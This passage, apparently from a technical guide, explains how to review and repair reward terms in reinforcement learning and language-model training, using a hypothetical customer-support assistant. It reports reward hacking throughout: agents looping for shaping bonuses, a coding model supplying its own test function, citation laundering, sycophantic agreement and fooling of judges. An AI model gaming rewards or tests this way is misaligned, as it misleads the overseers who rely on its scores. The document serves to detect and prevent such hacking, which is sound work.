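Each later state's potential is added when the system arrives and subtracted when it leaves. The discounts match, so the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, and no policy can affect that. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. Policies that were nearly the best also remain so, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the paper.

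Suppose that a system can move between two states, a and b, that γ is 0.9, and that Φ(a) = 0 and Φ(b) = 1. The step from a to b earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the step back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The step back comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.9 and the loop adds up to zero. A plain bonus of 1 for each step into b has no such deduction, and over endless loops it is worth

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + ... = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

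The table compares the two for a system that starts in a and can also stay where it is.

| Behaviour | Total from potential-based term | Total from plain bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in a | 0 | 0 |
| Move to b and stay there | 0.9 − 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 0 | 1 |
| Loop between a and b for ever | 0 | 5.3 |

The plain bonus makes looping worth more than arriving, and a real system has exploited this kind of mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

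Klassen gives a simpler version in which every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step forward adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats them for long enough outscores one that reaches the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, and there is no discounting, the step back subtracts an extra 3 and the two steps total −2.

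A reviewer can test for this form without knowing what the designer intended, by checking whether the term's discounted contributions from a given starting state add up to the same total whatever the system does. The agreement term fails this test because an agreeing reply earns 0.5 and a plain reply to the same customer earns 0. When training scores a single reply and then stops, a potential-based term can only add the same amount to every possible reply. A term that favours one reply over another therefore doesn't have this form, so the theorem covers very few of the terms in a typical language model's reward.

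Some terms that look neutral can affect which policy is best. One example is the 0.01 that the car lost at every time step in the intersection reward Knox and colleagues analysed. With γ at 0.99, a potential of 1 everywhere would give exactly that deduction, since 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The deduction would have no effect on the best policy in a task that never ended, but a crossing does end, and the car can stop the deductions sooner by crossing or crashing.

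Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, may make the best policy worse unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, adds that their proof requires an assumption about which transitions between states are possible, and that later work has weakened this assumption. A term of another form may therefore be harmless in one product, but only because of facts about that product that can change, just as the refund term was harmless only while nobody asked for a refund.

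### When training is finite or imperfect

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a real training run may never find. During training, many learning algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the potential to a learner's initial Q-values leads to the same updates throughout training as giving it the shaping reward.

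So the term changes where the learner starts. A good potential starts it near the answer, while a bad one makes it explore the wrong places first. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state is the most long-run reward the system can earn from there. With unlimited training the choice of potential wouldn't matter, but a team that deletes a helpful term and trains for the usual number of steps may get a worse policy, even though the goal hasn't changed. Wiewiora's proof applies to algorithms that keep Q-values, but language model training often adjusts the probabilities of replies directly, so the effect on learning may differ there.

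The cancellation also requires the discount factor in the term to match the one in training. Suppose somebody computes the two-state term with γ at 0.9, and a later engineer raises the training discount to 0.99 without updating the reward file. Each loop now contributes 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09, and looping forever contributes about −4.5. Staying in state a still contributes 0, so the previously neutral term now penalizes moving.

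Time limits cause a similar problem. If training cuts an episode off after three steps, a system in b at that point has collected 0.9³, or about 0.73, from the term, while one in a has collected nothing. The term therefore rewards being in b when the episode ends. Setting the potential to 0 at the end of the episode fixes this, because the last step then cancels whatever is left. A reviewer who finds a potential-based term should check how the code handles the last step and which discount factor it uses before relying on the theorem.

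### Means rewarded as ends

Many unreviewed terms reward something useful that nobody wants for its own sake. Van Roy (2025) observes in *Reward Learning* that a chess player protects the queen only because it helps to win, and that a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else expresses the goal completely. In less tidy tasks, designers often also reward steps along the way. One might expect this to do little harm, since people value those steps too.

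Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that it can do a great deal. They distinguish a state's reward, which is what the person gets from being there, from its value, which also includes what the person can expect to get afterwards. A proxy conflates the two if, up to rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

for some β above 0 and up to 1. (This β measures the degree of conflation, and has nothing to do with the designers' reliability in inverse reward design.)

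The example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0 and the agent can try to move to the means, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability ε. At the means, the reward is −1 and the agent can either stay or move to the end. The end gives a large reward M, and the agent then returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should keep moving. The worst it can do is stay at the means forever, which gives an average of −1.

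Suppose the proxy is right everywhere except at the means, where it gives M/20 instead of −1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the means | −1 | 5 |

The agent that maximises the proxy never reaches the end. The reward at the end is twenty times as large, but reaching it commits the agent to about 100 steps in the common state, while the means gives a reward of 5 on every step. With these numbers, any proxy reward above 0.99 at the means, less than 1% of the reward at the end, produces the worst possible policy.

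Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, in this environment, any degree of conflation, however small, makes the proxy lead to an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their summary that even slight conflation causes severe misalignment is true in this sense, but slighter conflation requires a more extreme environment. For a β of 0.1, their proof uses an ε below about 0.033 and an M above 900. With ε at 1/15, which they use for a diagram, a reward of M/20 at the means would be too small to cause this outcome, because the threshold is M/16. The same term may therefore be harmless in one product and disastrous in another where success is rarer.

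Reward models trained on human choices are prone to this mistake. The standard method assumes that people comparing two short stretches of behaviour count only the reward within each. In Van Roy's example, a robot has to reach a treasure in the corner of a grid. On that assumption, people would be indifferent between two short paths that both stop before the treasure, but they prefer the one that gets closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps partly by what they expect to follow, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, so the two are completely conflated. With longer stretches, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value.

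Ibarz and others trained an agent on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Standing on the top rung is much easier to repeat than reaching the key, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

Rewarding a state's value directly is harmful because the agent receives the value of the top rung at every step it stays there. Using the value as a potential is safe because the agent gains it only once, on arrival, and loses it on leaving. Work by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and others, which Marklund and colleagues cite, fits this account. They studied a reward that measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. Maximising the exact reward preserves the best policy, but agents trained on a learned approximation of it did poorly in several environments.

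### Recognising a means

Marklund and colleagues name two properties of an environment that make it dangerous to conflate reward with value. First, the system can't often visit the states with high reward. Second, it can often visit some states that have high value but earn well below the average reward. They offer these as intuitions, because their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect learned rewards in practice to mix reward and value less neatly than their definition requires.

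One of their hypothetical cases resembles a customer-support product. An AI therapist treats patients who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists begin by asking a patient to hold off for perhaps a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts would probably give points for the short abstentions. Because a cured patient stops coming and generates no more reward, the system could score best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. The researchers accept that a responsible company would notice and correct this, but warn that another means might then take its place.

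For any term, a reviewer can ask whether the system can collect it repeatedly, whether it stops accruing after success, and whether anybody would want the rewarded behaviour if success never followed. In the support illustration, suppose the older team rewarded agreement because calm customers are more willing to try a fix. The term counts once per conversation, which limits how much reward the assistant can get by agreeing. If a programmer left the weight at 0.5 but changed the code to score every reply, with a limit of ten replies, an assistant that agreed and fixed the problem immediately would earn 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5. One that agreed ten times and withheld the fix until the last reply would earn 5.0 + 1.0 = 6.0.

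To find out whether agreement is only a means, the reviewer could show the designers two conversations that both leave the problem unsolved, one with agreement and one without. If the designers have no preference, the agreement term was probably a proxy for something else. The conversations need to be complete, because a designer who sees only the opening may prefer the agreeable one because it looks likely to end well. The reviewer would then have repeated the mistake that produces conflated reward models.

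### Unhackable and simplified rewards

Some terms are neither learning aids nor means. They reward something the designers care about a little, and the team would like to drop them to keep the reward simple. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives definitions for deciding when this is safe. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. Two rewards can still be unhackable if one scores a pair of policies equally and the other does not.

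A simplification is a stricter kind of unhackable reward. It keeps every tie in the original, never reverses a preference, and turns at least one preference into a tie. A reward that ranks all policies equally meets this definition but is useless, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

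| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Choice that the two rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone, or bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone |

In this example, it is safe to leave out one of the three rooms but not two. Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that omissions are fine if everything omitted matters less in total than any single remaining item. This works when the remaining items count equally, but it can fail when they don't. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 0.8 for the kitchen, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. The omitted 0.8 is less than either remaining reward, yet the proxy ranks the bedroom alone (1.5) above the attic and kitchen together (1), which are truly worth 1.8.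 The omitted total has to be compared with the smallest gap between the remaining scores. In their appendix, the researchers conclude that there is no obvious simple rule, and that one has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

Suppose the support assistant's designers turned out to want all three terms at their present weights, but the team had kept only "solved". The two dropped terms add at most 0.8 together, and a fix adds 1.0, so the two rewards would never rank replies in opposite orders if the assistant always knew whether a reply would fix the problem. Uncertainty makes the omission unsafe here, because correcting a mistaken customer with a hard fault works only 40% of the time. The full reward therefore ranks agreeing and granting the refund, at 0.8, above correcting the customer and refusing, at 0.4, while "solved" alone ranks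 them the other way.

### How the answer depends on the allowed policies

The cleaning robot is in the same position. With true rewards of 1, 1, 1 and a proxy of 1, 1, 0, the two rewards never rank two fixed choices of rooms in opposite orders. They can do so if the robot chooses at random. Suppose the kitchen is the room with a proxy reward of 0. A policy that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second is better.

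Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. A policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards differ in more than scale, and a policy's probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, some small shift will raise the policy's score under one reward and lower it under the other. The table gives their results for different sets of policies.

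| Policies the system may have | Which different rewards can be unhackable |
|---|---|
| All policies, including ones that act by chance | None, unless one of the rewards is trivial |
| Only policies within a fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones | None, unless one of the rewards is trivial |
| A finite list of policies that don't all behave alike | There is always at least one non-trivial example, and sometimes a simplification |
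| An infinite set that leaves no room for small adjustments in every direction | It depends on the set |

"Different" here means that the rewards rank the allowed policies differently. The second row shows that a team can't ignore bad or erratic policies on the assumption that training will avoid them. A language model assigns probabilities to its replies, and training adjusts those probabilities by small amounts, so its policies belong in one of the first two rows. If the model can take in only a limited amount of text, the theorem applies, and no deletion that changes how the reward ranks policies is safe in this sense.

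The third row applies to a team choosing between ten finished models. Deleting a term is safe for that choice if it doesn't change the order of any of the 45 pairs of models, but the same deletion could still be unsafe for the next training run.

Skalse and colleagues say that this definition of safety is arguably too strict. A single pair of policies that changes order counts as a failure, even if the two differ by a negligible amount or training would never find them. They suggest ignoring small losses of true reward or counting how many pairs change order, and they stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. Their result mainly rules out the argument that a term can be deleted because it is too minor for its absence to matter anywhere. A reviewer can test whether its absence matters in practice by rescoring and retraining.

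Deleting a term can also create more ties than the team intends. The robot's owner might decide not to care about the attic when the other two rooms are clean. A sum can express this only by setting the attic's reward to 0, which makes the robot ignore the attic in every other case too. The support designers might decide that agreeing with customers who are right doesn't matter. Setting the single weight to 0 would also remove any preference about agreeing with customers who are wrong, and a team that wanted to penalize that agreement would need a separate term.

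If the deleted term measured something the designers want, a policy may give that thing up entirely. Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about proxies that depend on only some of the things people care about. If extra amounts of each thing become less valuable and harder to obtain, maximising such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low. The system keeps sacrificing what the proxy omits for ever smaller gains in what it includes.

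### Why removal is not neutral

Setting a term's weight to 0 leaves something else to decide the behaviour that the term used to govern, so it isn't a neutral choice. Without the agreement term, an agreeing reply and a plain one get the same reward if both fix the problem, and the choice between them depends on the policy that training started from.

The formula that IR³ relies on implies that, when training has fully converged, two replies with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting policy. The same reward can therefore produce different assistants from different starting policies. Suppose the team deletes the term and continues training the current assistant, which agrees in 90% of conversations. It will still agree in 90% of them. If the team instead restarts from the original language model, and that model agreed in 60% of conversations, the new assistant will also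 agree in 60%.

A team that deletes a term rewarding agreement may still end up with an assistant that agrees too much, because the starting policy may already do so. The Llama model that Beigi and colleagues tested, for instance, was somewhat sycophantic before they applied any reinforcement learning. Adding mistaken customers to the training conversations would help, because "solved" then favours correcting them. When two replies fix the problem equally well, a team that wants one style has to reward it or accept whatever the starting policy does.

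A deleted term may also have been compensating for a flaw in another term. Suppose the "solved" grader in the illustration marks a conversation as solved whenever the customer stops writing. A curt brush-off makes 80% of customers give up. A proper reply, which agrees with a customer who is right, fixes 70% of problems, and the other customers keep writing.

| | Proper reply | Brush-off |
|---|---|---|
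| From "solved" | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| From "agreement" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total with the agreement term | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Total without it | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Problems fixed | 70% | 0% |

The agreement term poorly describes what anybody wants, but it has masked the flaw in the grader. Without it, the assistant would learn to drive customers away, and a reviewer who saw the results might wrongly conclude that agreement was valuable in itself.

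Published rewards contain similar dependencies. For example, deleting the length penalty from Sphinx's reward would let the code-review model gain points by padding its reviews. A term that corrects one grader can also become harmful when that grader is replaced. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models already penalize long answers, so a length penalty that offset an older model's bias toward long answers could worsen its replacement's bias against them. The reviewer therefore needs to know which version of each grader a term was meant to work with.

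Potential-based terms are the exception because the theorem guarantees that removing one doesn't change which policies are optimal, whatever else the reward contains. If a faulty grader makes brushing customers off the best policy, it is the best policy with or without the shaping term. But the term may have been steering a short training run away from discovering that policy, so removing it could still change how the assistant treats customers.

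## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

Few unreviewed terms are covered by a theorem showing that they are safe to delete, so the team usually has to weigh incomplete evidence. The choice of repair depends on how sure the team is of what the designers wanted, how much the term changes behaviour, and how bad and reversible a mistake would be.

The team should first check whether the term changes behaviour, including in situations outside the training environment. If it doesn't, the team can keep the term and document it. If it does and the intent is clear, the team picks the repair that best expresses that intent. If the intent is unclear, the team works out the expected value of each option across the candidate intentions. It can act on the best option if a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo. Otherwise it should suspend the term and ask what the designers intended.

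### What speaks for each option

Keeping a term avoids retraining the model and retuning the other settings, which were chosen with that term in the reward. Whoever decides to keep it should write a note with the evidence that the term is harmless and the changes that would be reasons to reconsider keeping it, such as a new grader or a new kind of customer.

Removing a term makes sense when the term rewards something nobody wants and no other term depends on it. Removal also leaves the next reviewer less to read. The team still has to check how the assistant behaves without the term, because its starting policy then determines that behavior.

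Reweighting makes sense when the designers want what the term measures, but less of it, and works badly when the term measures the wrong thing. In the support illustration, with an agreement weight of w, agreeing with a mistaken customer earns more expected reward than correcting them whenever the chance of a fix is below w. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 would get the assistant to correct customers whose faults it can fix 40% of the time, but it would still agree with those whose faults it can fix 10% of the time, and a tester is less likely to see the failure in these harder cases. A cap helps when the system can collect a term's reward repeatedly, as with the version of the agreement term that gave a reward on every reply.

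Redefining a term changes what it measures. The team could pay for agreement only when the assistant also fixes the problem:

R = solved × (1 + 0.5 × agreement)

Agreeing with a mistaken customer then scores 0, and correcting one with a hard fault scores 0.4 on average. But the new term inherits every flaw in the "solved" grader. If that grader counts a conversation as solved whenever the customer stops writing, an agreeable brush-off that makes the customer give up scores 1.5.

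A constraint is better when no amount of success elsewhere should make up for a violation. The team might maximise "solved" while keeping refunds that the company doesn't owe below 1% of requests. IR³'s capped training works this way. The team must be able to measure violations, and a limit on the average can hide violations concentrated in one group. A 1% limit overall would permit a 10% rate among a tenth of the customers.

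Suspending a term means setting its weight to 0 and having a person make the decisions it affected until someone with authority has chosen what to do with the term. This takes staff time and delays the product, so it is best kept for mistakes that are serious or hard to reverse.

### Working the choice for agreement

Suppose the customer is right, the assistant fixes the problem whether or not it agrees with the customer, and the fix is worth 1 to the designers. As in the earlier calculation, an assistant trained with the agreement term always agrees, one trained with the term reversed to −0.5 never does, and one trained without it agrees half the time.

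After the designers' one answer, the probabilities that they intended a weight of −0.5, 0 or +0.5 were 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20, so the expected weight is about −0.13. Keeping the term is therefore worth 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. Removing it halves the loss, and reversing it eliminates the loss. The table also covers mistaken customers with hard faults (p = 0.4), where the assistant agrees with the customer if the team keeps the term and corrects the customer otherwise.

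| Expected intended value | Keep | Remove | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer right, before the designers' answer | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Customer right, after the answer | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Customer mistaken, before the answer | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Customer mistaken, after the answer | −0.13 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In cases where the customer is right, a single answer reversed the order of the three options. That is too little evidence to justify penalising agreement, especially when the designers could answer another question in a few minutes.

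The case against keeping the term is much stronger, because with mistaken customers keeping it does more harm than good under both sets of probabilities. Even with the probabilities from before the answer, keeping it would do more good than harm overall only if mistaken customers with hard faults made up less than about 4% of conversations and all other customers were right.

Removing the term is never the worst option here. When the customer is right, removing it falls at most 0.25 short of the best choice, whatever the designers want, while keeping or reversing it can fall 0.5 short. The team could therefore remove the term now and ask more questions before deciding whether to penalise agreement. It should also restart training from the original model, because an assistant that still agreed 90% of the time would be worth barely more, when the customer is right, than one trained with the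 term in place.

### Why the refund term goes to the designers

The same arithmetic can't rank the options for refunds. The candidate weights of −0.3, 0 and +0.3 are still equally likely, so granting and refusing a refund have the same expected value. The choice will matter as soon as customers ask for refunds, because the current term favours paying all of them. A wrong refusal is also easier to undo than a wrong payment, since the company can pay a refused refund a week later but will seldom recover one that it paid by mistake.

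The team should therefore suspend the term, have staff handle refund requests, and ask the designers and the finance officer about refunds that are owed and refunds that aren't. The existing formula doesn't take into account whether a refund is owed, so if their answers differ between the two cases, the team will have to redefine the term or use a constraint.

### HERALD: testing a repair before training

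A team can test a repaired reward on saved outputs before paying for a training run. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, do this for a search agent, a language model that looks up passages and cites them in its answers. The agent's reward has seven terms:

R0 = 1.15·answer + 1.05·grounding + 0.30·format − 0.04·tool cost − 0.80·invalid actions − 0.55·hacking − 0.004·length

The hacking term is the average of seven yes-or-no flags, one of which detects citations of passages that the agent never retrieved. If only that flag is on, the average is 1/7 and the agent loses 0.55/7, or about 0.08. A reviewer who read only the weight could easily expect the penalty to be 0.55. Adding more flags would shrink the penalty further, to about 0.04 with fourteen.

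HERALD's counterfactual audit takes a saved answer, makes one edit that breaks a rule, and compares the two scores. The edit succeeds if the altered version scores at least as high as the original. Liu and colleagues tried three edits:

- deleting every search while keeping the answer and its citations
- citing a passage that doesn't exist
- replacing a citation with a real passage that the agent never retrieved, which they call citation laundering

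A program makes these edits exactly, so they avoid the unwanted changes a language model introduces when it rewrites text. For laundering, the program picks up to eight passages that share words with the question and the agent's answer, without access to the correct answer. The audit includes only cases in which an edit sets the intended flags and leaves the other checks unchanged, which left 593 questions from three question-answering benchmarks.

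| Reward | Searches deleted | Invented passage | Laundering, first passage tried | Laundering, best-scoring passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 0% | 0% | 4.30% | 6.66% |
| R0 and a laundering penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R0 and a penalty for each of the three violations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R0 and a broader set of penalties | 0% | 0% | 1.69% | 3.37% |

With no successes in 593 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.50% at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues report this upper bound beside each zero.

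To find the smallest repair, they tested all eight combinations of three extra penalties: 1.6 for answering without a search, 1.2 for laundering and 1.0 for an invented passage. The four combinations that included the laundering penalty stopped all three edits, while the other four left laundering at 6.66%, so the smallest repair is the laundering penalty alone. That penalty has to exceed the most that laundering can gain. The largest gain in the data was 0.81, so 1.2 was enough, but with a penalty of 0.6, laundering still succeeded 3.2% of the time.

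The broader set did worse because a new penalty can increase the gain from a violation if the original output incurs that penalty and the violation removes it. The set includes a penalty of 0.8 for citing a passage outside the benchmark's own list of supporting evidence. In one saved case, laundering gained 0.81 under R0 and lost 1.2 to a separate new penalty, for a net change of −0.39. But the original citation incurred the 0.8 penalty and its replacement did not, so the net change became +0.41. The broader set also penalised about a quarter of the answers that had followed the audit's rules for searching and citing.

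The minimal repair worked on saved outputs from four language models. Under R0, laundering with the best-scoring passage succeeded 10.6% to 19.6% of the time, depending on the model. With the extra penalty, it never succeeded.

Retraining results are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained one policy on R0 and one on the repaired reward, with the same starting model, random seed and budget of five million tokens. On 256 new questions from each benchmark, the repaired reward improved citation precision by 2.0 percentage points and reduced unsupported citations by 1.7. They could rule out a loss of more than 2 points in answer accuracy on two benchmarks, but not on the third.

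However, only 18 of 58,368 training trajectories incurred the new penalty, and laundering didn't become rarer. The policy trained on R0 never did it in 3,840 test answers, while the policy trained on the repaired reward did it seven times. Because each reward had only one training run and the penalty applied so rarely, the improvement in citations could be ordinary variation between runs. The audit gives good evidence about what the reward favours, but much less about how the repair affected the agent.

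Part of the difficulty comes from the training method, GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group has the same violation, they all lose the same amount and the penalty has no effect. This happened in two of the seven groups where the laundering penalty applied. It could also happen often with the support assistant. If the assistant agrees 90% of the time and training compares eight replies to each prompt, all eight will agree in about 43% of groups, and a penalty for agreement would have no effect in those groups.

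### A penalty is a new term

The laundering penalty has its own formula, weight and possible side effects, so it needs the same review as any other term. This is harder to arrange when a system writes penalties during training, as Dynalize does in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026). Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty. Another model checks every response against the current list and subtracts 0.5 for each penalty that applies. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

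Dynalize worked well in the researchers' tests. They trained a model to reply to mental-health patients and scored it on an outside benchmark. With the reward model alone, the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising. With Dynalize, the score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In a separate test on short stories, the policy trained without penalties eventually put the word "galactic" in almost every story.

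Dynalize wrote 20 penalties during the counselling run, and training used each one without waiting for a person's approval. All had the same weight, however serious the fault. One penalized replies that begin with "Okay". Without penalties, the share of replies that began this way had grown to about 60%. Baldo and colleagues point out that this opening is a problem only when most replies use it, but the penalty applies to every reply that does, so it discourages the opening altogether. The benchmark results suggest that the list did more good than harm, but a person could have read all 20 penalties in a few minutes.

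The researchers also tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original set of about 30,000 and retrained the model. In each new comparison, the worse response showed one of the faults that Dynalize had found. A new policy still learned to exploit the retrained reward model, mostly in different ways. A team therefore has to check for new faults as well as the old ones after a repair.

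### Cleaning the data and retraining

A new reward doesn't change the data the old one helped produce, which is partly why the goblin habit in OpenAI's models persisted after the reward for it was removed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can also amplify exploits a model learned in earlier fine-tuning. Before retraining, the team should trace which fine-tuning examples, preference comparisons and starting checkpoints came from the old reward.

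Removing incorrect answers may leave examples of cheating in the data. In coding experiments reported in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to write its own version of the test function, which the grader then ran. Some of these responses also solved the problem correctly. In the runs where the researchers' countermeasure failed, 84% to 95% of responses late in training supplied their own test function, but only 36% to 52% cheated and failed the real tests. A filter that kept every correct solution would therefore have kept many responses that supplied their own test function.

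For the support assistant, filtering out wrong answers would do even less to reduce agreement. The customer was right in all 1,000 logged conversations, so no agreeing reply was wrong, but 90% of the replies would still teach the next model to agree. The team would do better to rewrite some of those replies in a plainer style and add conversations in which the assistant corrects a customer.

Retraining should use more than one random seed and run for as long as the real training will. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention earlier work in which a reward learned from human feedback failed when used to train a new policy. Their own repaired rewards mostly still worked with new seeds and longer training. They still advise training for the same number of steps as during the repair, because a correction that works for a short run may not work for a longer one.

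Some exploits take a long time to appear. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a language-model judge, such as a bonus of 0.5 for praising one's own answer. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. A team that stopped checking at step 60 would have seen no exploitation in any of the runs. The policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already common in good answers, as agreeing with customers is when they are usually right.

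### Testing for the intended behaviour

A repair, like an ablation, needs to be tested with a measure other than the reward and in situations that training didn't use. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter.

They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. One version learned from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, three leading models from different companies checked the answers against the same rubrics. For each interval, the researchers calculated:

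exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Looking only at new credits separates what the model learns in training from what it could already do. With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

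A better grader solved only part of the problem. On medical questions with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

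A possible reason is that the rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 8.6% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation, since they didn't retrain on rubrics with a different balance.

A held-out test can share the reward's flaw. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving on HealthBench until the end, but this may not be independent confirmation. About three quarters of HealthBench's weight is also on what an answer contains, so it may favour the same long answers. Outside judges can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of grader errors, describes policies whose answers fooled both the judge they trained against and the better judge that was supposed to catch them. People should therefore read at least a sample of the answers.

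For the support assistant, the team could reuse the earlier test with 100 mistaken customers. Removing the agreement term should raise the number of fixed problems from 63 to 75. Such a difference typically varies by four or five by chance, so 100 conversations are enough to show that this repair works, but too few to detect a side effect that reduces fixes by three. The test should also include customers who are right, in case the assistant has started to contradict them, and both kinds of refund request.

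### Comparing checkpoints

Testing only the final model can miss when training went wrong. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The grader's own score kept rising to the end or very near it, so someone watching only that score would have seen no reason to stop.

The researchers found a warning sign that needs no outside judges. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to give those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria, and it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The gap measures progress on the rubric, though, so it wouldn't reveal that the rubric itself is incomplete.

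Exploitation can also fade and come back. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that some models moved from hacking to solving problems properly, then returned to hacking when proper solutions earned too little reward. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each training update made the relapse happen sooner. Someone who tested only one checkpoint from between the two periods of hacking would have thought the problem was solved.

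Comparing early and late outputs helps reveal changes of style that may look normal in any one response. Wang and colleagues built an agent that does this from training logs, without access to the separate scores for quality and bias. It detected the exploit in all six affected runs, while monitors that judged each step separately missed three. Verma similarly argues for reading an agent's transcripts as well as tracking its scores. He thinks the transcripts would have exposed his search agent's decline, because they showed it searching without using what it found.

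### What selective auditing costs

A team can also keep checking during training by having people or a more expensive grader review some of the outputs that the ordinary grader accepts. Moya and colleagues prove that collecting more verdicts from the ordinary grader can't replace these audits, because the training record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong.

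In one experiment, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them. A small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer and correcting the training updates raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

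Random audits did much worse than targeted ones in Li and colleagues' coding experiments. The researchers started with a model that was already cheating in about a quarter of its responses and audited a third of the responses that passed the ordinary tests. When they chose responses to audit at random, cheating rose to between 46% and 56%, about as high as with no audits (53%). When they audited the groups with the fewest passing responses first, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps, with roughly half as many audits.

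The order matters because GRPO compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. In a group of 16 that contains only failures and undetected cheats, a lone cheat gets an advantage of 3.75. If eight cheats pass, each gets 0.97, and if fifteen pass, each gets 0.25. An audit therefore prevents the most harm on prompts where few responses pass.

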